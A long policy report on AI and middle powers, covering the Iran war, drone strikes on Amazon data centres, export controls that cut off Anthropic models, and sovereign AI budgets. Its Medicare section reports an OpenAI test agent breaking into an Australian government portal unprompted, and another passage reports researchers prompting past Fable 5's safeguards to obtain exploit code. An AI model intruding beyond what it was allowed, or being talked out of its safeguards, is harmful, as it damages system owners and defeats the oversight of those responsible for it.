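The war did change the balance of power between Iran and its opponents. In *STATEMENT FROM ADM. BRAD COOPER BEFORE THE HOUSE COMMITTEE ON ARMED SERVICES*, Cooper (2026), who commanded the campaign, claimed that it had damaged or destroyed over 85% of Iran's missile, drone and naval industry, and that Iran could no longer project power across the region. He also said that Iran was still threatening merchant ships and that American forces were still enforcing a blockade, which suggests that Iran had not given in.

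AI's contribution to this result is unknown. The United States spends roughly a hundred times as much on its armed forces as Iran does, and Israel fought alongside it. Cooper mostly credited an air-defence network shared with Arab partners for limiting the damage from Iranian missiles and drones. AI could plausibly have shortened the war or saved American aircraft and crews, but there is no good reason to think Iran would have kept its air defences and navy if American planners had worked more slowly.

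### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

Iran was much the weaker side in AI but still damaged infrastructure that AI runs on. On 2 March Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services, confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* reports that the company had earlier blamed a fire at one site on unspecified "objects". Amazon expected a prolonged recovery, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

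Later in March, drone activity disrupted the Bahrain service again. The Nation (Thailand)'s *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* cites a Reuters report that the initial strike in the Emirates was the first time military action was known to have disrupted a major American technology company's data centre.

The reason for the strikes is less certain than the damage. Torre News' *Amazon's Bahrain data center targeted by Iran for support of U.S. military* (2026) relays Iranian state media's claim that Iran hit the Bahrain site because it supported American forces. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the US military uses AWS to run an unclassified version of Claude, but the military has not disclosed whether the strikes affected its operations. The services known to have been affected were mostly civilian, including banking, payments and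 food delivery.

An attack drone of the kind Iran builds costs tens of thousands of dollars, while a large data centre costs hundreds of millions or more. A state that is far behind in AI can therefore do expensive damage to one that is ahead, if the data centres are within range. Amazon could offer its customers capacity elsewhere, but Bahrain and the Emirates remained within range, and organisations that have to keep their data inside the country may not be able to use a data centre abroad. Hosting American computers brings a middle power investment and faster services, but it can also make the country a target in America's wars.

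### More investment, but little sign of a shift in output

American private investment in AI has grown a great deal since 2024. Segal quotes OpenAI researchers who think it plausible that private spending on advanced AI now exceeds the military research budget of nearly every country. The leading developers' revenue has also grown quickly. But investment is spending in the hope of later gains, and revenue measures what customers pay for AI, which may be more or less than it is worth to them.

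Revenue is also a poor guide to which country benefits. Suppose a German manufacturer pays an American developer $1 million a year and saves $3 million in other costs. American output rises by $1 million, while the German firm is $2 million better off. Segal notes that middle powers hope spreading AI through their economies will matter at least as much as inventing it, as it does in this example.

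But AI adoption has been slow to affect measured productivity. In one of the most careful studies, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard combined surveys of 25,000 Danish workers with official employment records. Chatbot users saved about 3% of their working time on average. Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of 11 occupations, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents were common, so the effect may be larger now.

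Technical workers reported much larger gains to METR, but these were their own estimates, and AI is unusually capable in their field. A company whose programmers write code twice as fast does not sell twice as much software unless customers want the extra software and the rest of the company keeps up.

The clearest change in national output so far has come from making AI hardware. Taiwan produces most of the world's advanced AI chips, and its economy grew by more than 7% in 2025, largely because of exports of AI equipment. This growth came from selling to the AI industry, so it doesn't show that having better AI makes a country richer than its rivals.

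A shift caused by AI itself would take years to show up in the statistics. If AI added a percentage point to American growth every year and did nothing for anyone else, the American share of world output would rise from about 25% to only about 26% after five years. Changes in exchange rates can easily move that share by more than a point. The statistics are therefore enough to rule out a sudden economic takeover by the leading AI power, but not yet the beginning of a slow one.

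It is also unclear which country such a shift would favour. Frederick Kempe, president of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, thinks American companies may have the commercial lead in language models while China is ahead in applying AI to robotics and manufacturing. If he is right, the country with the best models may not gain the most from AI in its factories.

### The Medicare breach

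In June 2026 an AI agent run by the American company OpenAI broke into an Australian government website without anyone having told it to. OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

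The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then got past the restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. There it read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or passwords.

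| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal. |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident. |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff notice the email. |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline. |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach. |
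| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes it public. |

The government therefore heard nothing for 83 days. OpenAI had a record of the break-in for at least 29 of those days. It then emailed a mailbox for security tips from the public, where the message sat for almost 36 hours. OpenAI explained its delay by saying it had been "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

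Albanese complained directly to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese also wanted to know why the government's own systems had not detected the breach.

The breach did little damage. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles calls the impact "relatively minor". The portal was an old system, separate from the rest of Medicare, that researchers used to look up aggregate statistics. A human intruder might well have found the same weakness. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the breach was "not super-sophisticated".

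That makes the failure to detect it more worrying. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not reported it. A more capable agent with a hostile owner would have had less reason to leave traces, and its owner would not have reported the breach. If the agency had noticed the intrusion in June, it might have had trouble telling an American company's accident from a foreign intelligence operation.

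Australia would have been just as exposed even if its government had banned every American AI product from its offices, because the agent reached the portal over the public internet during a test that a company abroad was running. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations around the world of incidents in which its agents acted in unintended ways. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had looked for unauthorised activity by its models on Australian government systems and found none.

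Australia got no early warning, even though it is a close American ally. OpenAI could choose whether and when to report such a breach. After news reports that OpenAI was disclosing other incidents, an employee in the office of the minister responsible for Services Australia asked the agency's security chief whether the company would publicise this one too. The security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything unless both sides agreed. For a few days, a foreign company could have decided when Australians learned about a breach of their government's systems.

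Australia did have some ways to respond. Kwon travelled from the United States to answer the inquiry's questions, and both OpenAI and Anthropic said they would welcome a duty to report such incidents. In November the government accepted all of its review's recommendations. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that AI companies will have to report incidents immediately, and that a new regulator with the power to impose penalties will evaluate models. The government plans to introduce the law in 2027.

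Such a law should shorten the 29 days between OpenAI recording the breach and sending its email. It would do less to shorten the 54 days before that, when OpenAI had apparently not noticed the breach either. That would require better monitoring by the companies or by the Australian government, and the government can directly order only its own. The breach showed that a middle power can depend on a foreign company's honesty and record-keeping for news about its own security, although it did not make the United States more powerful.

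### What would count as a shift in the balance

The most direct sign of a shift in power would be a government giving in to a demand because it feared what another state's AI could do. In war, a convincing case would be a state with better AI defeating an opponent that matched it in money, weapons and allies. In cyber operations, it would be a state repeatedly getting into a rival's well-defended systems while keeping the rival out of its own. In the economy, it would be a lasting change in states' shares of world output that exchange rates, energy prices and chip exports could not explain.

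Nobody has publicly documented any of these. The American campaign against Iran comes closest, since a state used AI in a war that left its opponent much weaker, but the two sides were too unequal for the result to reveal much about AI. The absence of evidence means less in espionage than elsewhere, because a successful intruder tries to stay hidden and an embarrassed victim may keep quiet. A large shift in what one government knows about another could therefore go unnoticed for years, while a large shift in output would be hard to hide.

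Power can also shift before anyone uses a capability, if governments expect it to matter and adjust their behaviour. Kempe says that finance officials and central bankers at international meetings in April 2026 raised Mythos Preview with him and his colleagues in private as often as they raised slow growth or debt. This is one man's account of private conversations, and it does not show that any government has yet made concessions. But the officials were worried about a model that only a few dozen organisations chosen by a private American company could use.

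## Can a middle power be cut off from frontier AI?

A middle power can lose access to a frontier model within hours. This happened in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models. The company could comply only by switching them off for everyone. The public model came back after 19 days, but the European Union's cybersecurity agency did not get access to the more powerful one until September.

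### The June cut-off, day by day

Anthropic gave its own account in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and, after the order ended, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown describes the government's letters in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Anthropic offers Mythos Preview to about 150 more organisations, based in more than 15 countries. The White House issues an order setting up voluntary reviews of new models. |
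| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected cybersecurity partners. |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department orders Anthropic to stop foreign access to both. Anthropic switches them off for all customers. |
| 23 June | A customer sues the government. |
| 26 June | Commerce lets a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5. OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to a small group only. |
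| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both Anthropic models. |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide. |

Accounts differ on whether access ended everywhere or only abroad. The order in Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter of 12 June applied to foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including those in the United States, as News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports from a copy that Bloomberg obtained. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, including Americans.

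The cut-off was also narrower than some summaries suggest. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy and two colleagues, Carnegie, 2026) says that Anthropic had extended Mythos to fifteen partner countries less than two weeks before foreigners lost it. But Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* concerned the older Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered to organisations that first had to meet security requirements. *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India* (The Free Press Journal) names India, Canada, Germany and Japan among the countries involved. The June order covered only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic promised that its other models would stay available. Partners abroad that already had Mythos Preview should therefore have kept it, although Anthropic did not mention that model by name.

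The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

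The filter largely fixed the bypass, but an administration official gave a broader reason for the block. The official said in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security. The same reason could apply to every future model that is better at hacking, and allies would have to wait each time for American agencies to finish.

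### How export law reaches a model on the internet

American export law covers software and technical knowledge as well as physical goods. Because a company can share knowledge without sending anything across a border, the regulations treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export, and it is how the order could apply to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

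Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. Commerce can send one without first publishing a draft rule or inviting comments. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and they often come before a broader public rule.

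The letter relied on two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other concerns items that could reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. It is hard to see how the second could justify requiring a licence for a hospital in Canada, and Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds.

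It is also unclear what Anthropic exports when someone in Paris asks its model a question. The model's parameters are clearly technology, but they stay on the company's servers, so a control on them would affect foreign employees but not ordinary users. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests that some of the model's answers might count as technology, because the regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items. By that reasoning, Anthropic might need a licence to send working attack code to Paris, but would not need one to send a translated letter.

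The June order went further and treated all access as an export. Commerce had told companies in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

The government could argue that access to a model amounts to handing over the technology, because a user can copy much of the model's ability through distillation. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulations let companies give foreigners in the United States the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility does not make sharing the program an export, it is hard to see why distillation should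 make access to a model one.

The 23 June lawsuit raised similar objections, but the controls ended a week later, so a court may never rule on them. Even a ruling against the government would protect allies only until Congress passed the remote-access bill.

### What notice or appeal does an ally get?

Very few people can make the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the order and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but Commerce can send an is-informed letter without their formal approval. The State Department, which allied diplomats would normally call first, may therefore have no formal role.

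The procedure also gives a foreign government no right to advance notice. At 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic itself received the letter, which took effect immediately. The exporter normally applies for the licence, so a ministry in Seoul would have depended on Anthropic to apply.

A company can sue. The customer in the June lawsuit did so because some of its employees work in Canada. But the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions from the usual grounds for challenging an American agency, which leaves mainly claims that officials violated the constitution or exceeded their powers. A foreign government's realistic option is diplomacy, probably in private. In *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, written shortly before the July summit in Ankara, Stanciuc (2026) expected the argument over access to stay in informal talks outside the official sessions.

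### Requests without an order

The US government restricted GPT-5.6 without using export law. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, OpenAI confirmed that it was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request and had told the government who they were.

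Winter-Levy and his colleagues write that the government "barred" the public release, a stronger claim than OpenAI itself made. Still, OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that refused. The official who spoke to Axios about Anthropic said the administration had first asked the company to pause its release, without success. Kessler later told Congress that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit a model's distribution if they do not cooperate.

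An informal request is in some ways worse for an ally than an order, because there may be no document to read, no licence to apply for and nothing to challenge in court. It can also be hard to tell who made the decision. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that two people told CNBC in July that the administration was choosing which organisations could use new models, while a White House official denied that it approved private companies' releases.

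Britain had the same difficulty on 1 September, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI, the British government's testing institute. The Financial Times found that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*. Anthropic did not explain why.

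Politico gave a possible explanation on 24 September. The Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes an unnamed senior American official calling this the policy for "every new frontier model". The White House wanted time to secure American systems first, much as it had in June. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

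AISI had nevertheless tested GPT-6 Astra before its release that month. Both can be true if British testers could start once the American review ended. But under the June framework, developers share a model with the US government up to 30 days before release. If the American review took all 30 days, British testers would get the model on the same day as the public, or later if there was no public release.

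On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had dropped the request and that developers could again give AISI early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) adds that neither the companies nor Trump's representatives had responded to requests for comment. Britain has one of the world's best-funded testing institutes and is a close US ally, yet it lost and regained early access within weeks, mostly through anonymous briefings.

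### Staged releases and shortages

A developer can also limit access for its own reasons, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April. A government left off the list of partners can negotiate with the company, either by meeting its security requirements or by showing that a power grid or payment system depends on the software the government wants to check. Negotiating helps much less if Washington has asked for the restriction.

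A shortage of compute could limit a middle power's access to frontier AI even if nobody decides to restrict foreigners. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic let subscribers on several plans spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it for a week, after which they had to buy credits. A rich ministry can pay for credits, but money may not be enough if there is too little capacity for everyone.

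Suppose a developer can meet 100 units of demand, but American customers want 70 and foreign customers want 50. If the developer cuts all customers by the same proportion, each gets about 17% less than they want. If it serves Americans first, foreign customers get 40% less. The Defense Production Act makes the second outcome more likely, because it allows the US president to put defence contracts ahead of other orders. A long-term contract for reserved capacity would protect a middle power against ordinary shortages, but probably not against the president's use of the Act.

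### Refusal in wartime

In wartime, a supplier may also restrict service because it objects to what the customer is doing. Ukraine's army came to depend on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, soon after Russia invaded in 2022. That year Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on coverage near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet, because he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major escalation. Reuters later reported that he had also ordered a shutdown in parts of southern Ukraine during a counter-offensive. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Ukraine kept using Starlink because it had no comparable replacement.

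Planet Labs, an American satellite imaging company, withheld images from customers at the US government's request. During the war with Iran, it first delayed its images of the region and then, in April 2026, stopped releasing them until further notice, with exceptions for urgent cases. Customers who had nothing to do with the fighting lost access along with those who might have helped Iran.

AI developers could refuse in either way. Anthropic has already declined to let the American military use Claude in fully autonomous weapons, as Harris and Cho recount in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, and a developer could more easily refuse a foreign military than its own. Washington might also ask a developer to limit an ally's use of a model if Washington opposed the ally's operation or feared being drawn into it.

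Even a short refusal of access could be serious. In a war as fast as the American campaign against Iran, a 19-day interruption could outlast the decisive phase. The danger is greater for a state that has built a foreign model into air defence or logistics than for one that uses it to draft reports. Armed forces could reduce the risk by practising without the model, as they already do without satellite navigation.

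### Would a data centre at home help?

An American model would remain subject to American law even if it ran in a data centre in an allied country. The June order required a licence for exports, for re-exports from one foreign country to another, and for transfers within a single country. If Anthropic ran Mythos on servers near London, a similar order could require a licence to let a British ministry use it. The company would also still have staff, property and most of its business in the United States.

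A local data centre protects access to AI if undersea cables are damaged, and a contract can reserve its capacity for local users. It also gives the host government physical control of the machines. The government could seize them in an emergency, but the developer might have encrypted the model and kept the keys abroad. Even if the seizure succeeded, the model would receive no further updates, and the country would probably lose its chance of getting the next one.

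Contracts could offer more protection than they do now. In 2025 Microsoft promised European governments that it would go to court to fight any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. It also promised to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it had to stop. A frontier developer could similarly leave a copy of its model with a trusted local operator. But export law covers sending the model's parameters abroad more clearly than any other part of the business, so the US government could block the arrangement before it started.

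Local hardware protects a country from a cutoff much more if the operator is also local and the model is open-weight, because then nobody abroad can switch the system off. The country would still need foreign chips to expand the system or replace broken parts.

### Are Chinese models a safer supply?

A Chinese model on servers in China is at least as easy to cut off as an American one. Beijing keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export without permission. In 2020 it added personalised recommendation algorithms, which gave it a say over the sale of TikTok's American business. In January 2026 the Commerce Ministry said it would examine Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders that had moved to Singapore. Beijing evidently wants to control where Chinese AI technology goes, and a foreign customer would have little hope of overturning a cutoff in a Chinese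 court.

Open-weight models are far safer from being cut off, because once a government has downloaded the parameters, neither the developer nor Beijing can take them back. DeepSeek, for example, published its R1 model in 2025 under a licence that lets anyone use and change it. Anthropic's tests in June suggest that such models are useful for some security work, since Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable 5 in the Amazon report. The tests don't show that Kimi K2.7 could match Mythos on harder tasks.

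The supply of new models is less certain. A company that is behind can win users by publishing its models, but as it catches up, it has more to lose by giving competitors its best work. Alibaba has published many of its Qwen models, but in 2025 it kept the largest, Qwen3-Max, on its own servers. The Chinese government could also stop publication by adding model parameters to its export catalogue. Its reason might be the same as Washington's in June, since anyone could attack Chinese networks with a published model that is good at hacking.

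If developers stopped publishing models, the harm would depend on the task. A model that translates tax forms well today will still do so in five years. But defenders who use a model to find software flaws are competing with attackers whose tools keep improving, so a copy that never improves soon loses much of its value.

Chinese open-weight models are therefore a good fallback for a middle power if the US government orders it cut off from American models, as long as it already has the hardware and staff to run them. Washington and Beijing are unlikely to cut off the same country for the same reason, but a war over Taiwan could interrupt both new Chinese models and the supply of advanced chips.

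### How reassuring was the quick return?

In *The Anthropic episode*, the French law professor Théodore Christakis argues against reading the June order as a deliberate "kill switch" against allies. He accepts that it may have been a mistaken or disproportionate response to a security problem, but he does not see it as an attack on Europe. The evidence supports him. In practice the order cut off Americans too, nobody is known to have demanded anything from an allied government in exchange for access, and the US government lifted the controls once it had agreed on safeguards with Anthropic.

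Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, agrees about the motive but finds it more alarming. He thinks Washington hardly considered its allies, who lost access as a side effect of a domestic dispute, and he doubts that economic ties can restrain such an administration. This goes too far, because Washington reversed both the June order and the later request about British testing, and had commercial reasons to. But a threat to retaliate can only deter officials who consider it before they act.

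Commercial pressure makes a long ban on public models unlikely. Anthropic wants foreign revenue, and it publicly objected to the order on the day it arrived. A long ban would also push customers towards Chinese competitors, which CEPA, a Washington think tank, thinks were already gaining ground during the dispute. But Anthropic still switched off the models within hours of receiving the order, despite its objection.

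The damage was small partly because Fable 5 was only three days old, so few organisations can have come to depend on it. Older Claude models also kept working. But the outage lasted 19 days, whereas cloud companies often promise less than nine hours of downtime a year. If Washington had cut off a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year, an outage of that length would have done much more harm.

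The order in which access returned should also worry foreign governments. American organisations got Mythos 5 back on 26 June, and the general public got Fable 5 on 1 July. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, only in September, by which time American organisations had Mythos 5.1. Commercial pressure is weakest for these restricted models, because they have few customers and raise the greatest security concerns. A middle power can reasonably expect to keep buying ordinary commercial models, with occasional interruptions, but should not count on prompt access to the best cyber models. Winter-Levy and his colleagues expect restrictions to become more aggressive if AI progress accelerates.

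Agreements since October have not changed this. On 3 December the White House and six companies set deadlines for internal controls and outside audits of AI models, but none of the milestones listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* covers foreign access. In November the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains and infrastructure. NTV's *ABD ve 9 ülke arasında yeni yapay zeka anlaşması* (2026) names nine partners: Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) appears to describe the same agreement, but it reports eight partners and says the purpose is to protect AI technology from risks involving China.

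Neither report mentions a promise to keep frontier models available. An agreement to protect sensitive technology could even lead to more controls on it. But the declaration sets up a working group, where the partners could ask for what they lacked in June, such as advance notice of an order and an exemption for their network defenders. No EU member is on NTV's list of signatories.

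## Should middle powers build their own frontier models, pool resources or adopt those of others?

Most middle powers would do better to adopt foreign models and keep an open-weight model as a fallback than to build a frontier model. Building one makes sense only if the best models become far more useful than the alternatives and middle powers cannot rely on access to them. Even then, building one would probably take a coalition of rich states and roughly $500 billion.

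### Carnegie's four cases

In October 2026 Winter-Levy and his colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment framed the choice in terms of how fast the frontier advances and the "frontier premium", the gap in usefulness between the best systems and open-weight or other cheap alternatives.

| | Large frontier premium | Small frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast progress** | Chokepoint World | Transform or Die |
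| **Slow progress** | Tiered Access | Adopt for Advantage |

In Chokepoint World, one company or a small group builds systems that nobody else can easily copy, because performance depends on huge amounts of compute and the developers have learned to block distillation. The United States then has the motive and the means to keep the best systems to itself. The Carnegie team thinks the best option for some middle powers would be to control something in the supply chain that the United States needs.

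In Transform or Die, progress is just as fast but good models are cheap and widely available. States gain by reorganising their companies, ministries and armies faster than others. That may be hard in countries where workers rarely change jobs. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, a summary of an interview, describes a contest between firms that combine people with AI and firms that employ almost nobody. If workers cannot move to tasks that people still do better than AI, the firms that combine the two lose and workers are laid off anyway.

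In Tiered Access, the best models stay well ahead but improve slowly, so governments have time to negotiate access to them. This favours trusted customers. Leicht, a Carnegie fellow, told 80,000 Hours that foreign firms seeking restricted cyber models would have to meet American security standards and show that they had no worrying ties to China.

In Adopt for Advantage, the least dramatic case, AI spreads like earlier general-purpose technologies, and a country benefits by training people to use cheap models well. Money spent on a national frontier model would mostly go to waste.

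The two variables are related, because progress that depends on ever more compute would be both fast and hard to copy. The premium also varies by task and is larger in network defence than in routine office work, so a country can face two cases at once.

Recent prices give a rough idea of the premium for frontier models. Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reported in July that an average task in one set of tests cost $2.75 with Anthropic's Fable, $0.95 with Moonshot's Kimi K3 and $0.04 with DeepSeek's most capable system. Customers who pay almost 70 times DeepSeek's price must find Fable much better at something. But on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, customers used the top Chinese developers' models about as much as the top American developers' models in May. In June, use of the American models rose by two-thirds and use of the Chinese models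 tripled, which would put the Chinese share of their combined use at about 64%. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and probably care more about price than most, so other buyers may value frontier models more.

For routine work, then, the present looks most like Transform or Die. The premium is probably larger for long, complicated tasks.

### The price of a frontier developer

In his essay *The Moonshot*, Leicht estimates that a frontier developer outside the United States and China would cost $500 billion over four years. He warns that his numbers could be well off but expects them to be the right order of magnitude.

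| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips in secure data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Energy subsidies, payments to host regions and other measures to keep public support | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Using supercomputers and rented chips until the data centres are ready | $25 billion |
| Electricity, generation and grid improvements | $13 billion |
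| Use of foreign AI coding agents | $3 billion |

The average is $125 billion a year. Britain's defence ministry had a budget of about £62 billion ($83 billion) in 2025–26, and the government spent about £20 billion ($27 billion) on research and development. Acting alone, Britain would therefore have to spend one and a half times its defence budget, or more than four times its public research and development budget, on a single AI developer.

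American companies already spend on this scale. According to Leicht, Anthropic pays xAI $1.25 billion a month to rent one cluster. That is $15 billion a year, more than half of Britain's public research budget, for only part of Anthropic's compute. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) contrasts American capital spending of more than $700 billion in 2026 with national AI projects in the low billions. But much of the American total pays for serving customers, so a new developer would not have to match it.

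A coalition could afford the project. For the European Union, Canada and Australia together, $125 billion is about half a percent of yearly economic output. Germany alone set up a €500 billion infrastructure fund in 2025, although it will spend the money over 12 years.

Waiting would raise the price. Leicht expects each six months of delay to add about $100 billion. The Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI Initiative* estimates that the cost of developing a frontier model grows 3.5-fold a year, which means it would nearly double in six months. The two estimates cover different things, since Leicht's budget includes salaries and subsidies that need not grow as fast. If development costs kept growing 3.5-fold a year, a frontier model would cost 150 times as much after four years. Investors or treasuries would probably refuse to pay long before then, but nobody knows whether the Americans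 would stop before the middle powers did.

### What governments have funded

National programmes are far smaller than Leicht's project, and most of them pay for shared compute, research or smaller models.

| State | Main commitments |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £1 billion for public AI compute and up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit, both announced in mid-2025 |
| France | About €2.5 billion in public money for its AI strategy since 2018; €109 billion in mostly private and foreign pledges, announced in February 2025 |
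| Japan | Over ¥10 trillion ($65 billion) in support for chips and AI by 2030, announced in November 2024 |
| South Korea | ₩530 billion ($380 million) for national foundation models, announced in 2025; an AI budget of about ₩10 trillion ($7 billion) for 2026 |
| India | ₹104 billion ($1.25 billion) over five years for the IndiaAI Mission, approved in March 2024 |
| Canada | C$2 billion ($1.4 billion) for sovereign compute, announced in 2024 |

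The amounts are not strictly comparable, because Japan's figure includes chip factories and France's private pledges may never turn into data centres. Still, Leicht's project would spend the equivalent of India's five-year budget in less than four days.

Some models that governments have promoted as national depend on Chinese ones. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, Rakuten built Japan's largest model on DeepSeek V3, partly with government money. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, uses Alibaba's Qwen. South Korea has been stricter, and in January 2026 it dropped Naver from its national competition after finding that the company's entry used a Qwen component to process images.

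Adapting a foreign model is often sensible, because it costs much less than training one from scratch and the result can work better in Japanese or Malay. But the country doesn't learn how to train a frontier model this way, and it has to wait for the next Chinese release.

### What Mistral achieved with 4,000 chips

The French company Mistral comes closest to a European frontier developer. In October 2026 it introduced Large 4, a trillion-parameter model. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports that Mistral trained it from scratch in about two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres. At Leicht's prices, 4,000 chips would cost about $400 million to buy and install, less than a thousandth of his budget. But the final training run is only part of a developer's compute costs.

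Mistral published the parameters of Large 4 on 29 October, after three more weeks of training (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). The company is marketing the model partly as protection for businesses that worry about losing access to closed AI (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*).

The earlier preview version scored respectably in independent tests, but well below the frontier. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* reports that it scored 38 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the highest of any model from outside the United States and China. At least five Chinese open-weight models did better. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46 with about the same number of parameters. GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored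 42 with less than a third of the parameters and at less than a quarter of the cost per task. Size therefore does not explain Mistral's lower score, and even the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones.

The results in cybersecurity were more mixed. Mistral's Large 4 scored only 16% on one test, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 37%. On another, Large 4 scored 82%, ahead of every other model listed. Astra scored zero on that test and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1%, apparently because they refused tasks that looked like hacking. A network defender may therefore find a weaker model that performs such tasks more useful than a stronger one that refuses them.

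A few hundred million dollars' worth of chips can produce a useful model, but a government can download a better one from China for free. The case for supporting Mistral therefore depends on whether Europeans trust it more than its Chinese rivals, and on the value of keeping people in Europe who know how to train large models.

### Leicht's case for going all in

Leicht's argument rests on two premises: that the best AI will give its owners a decisive economic and military advantage, and that other countries cannot rely on the United States to share it. If both are true, a country without its own frontier model is at the mercy of those that have one. Any cheaper strategy relies on at least one of these premises being false.

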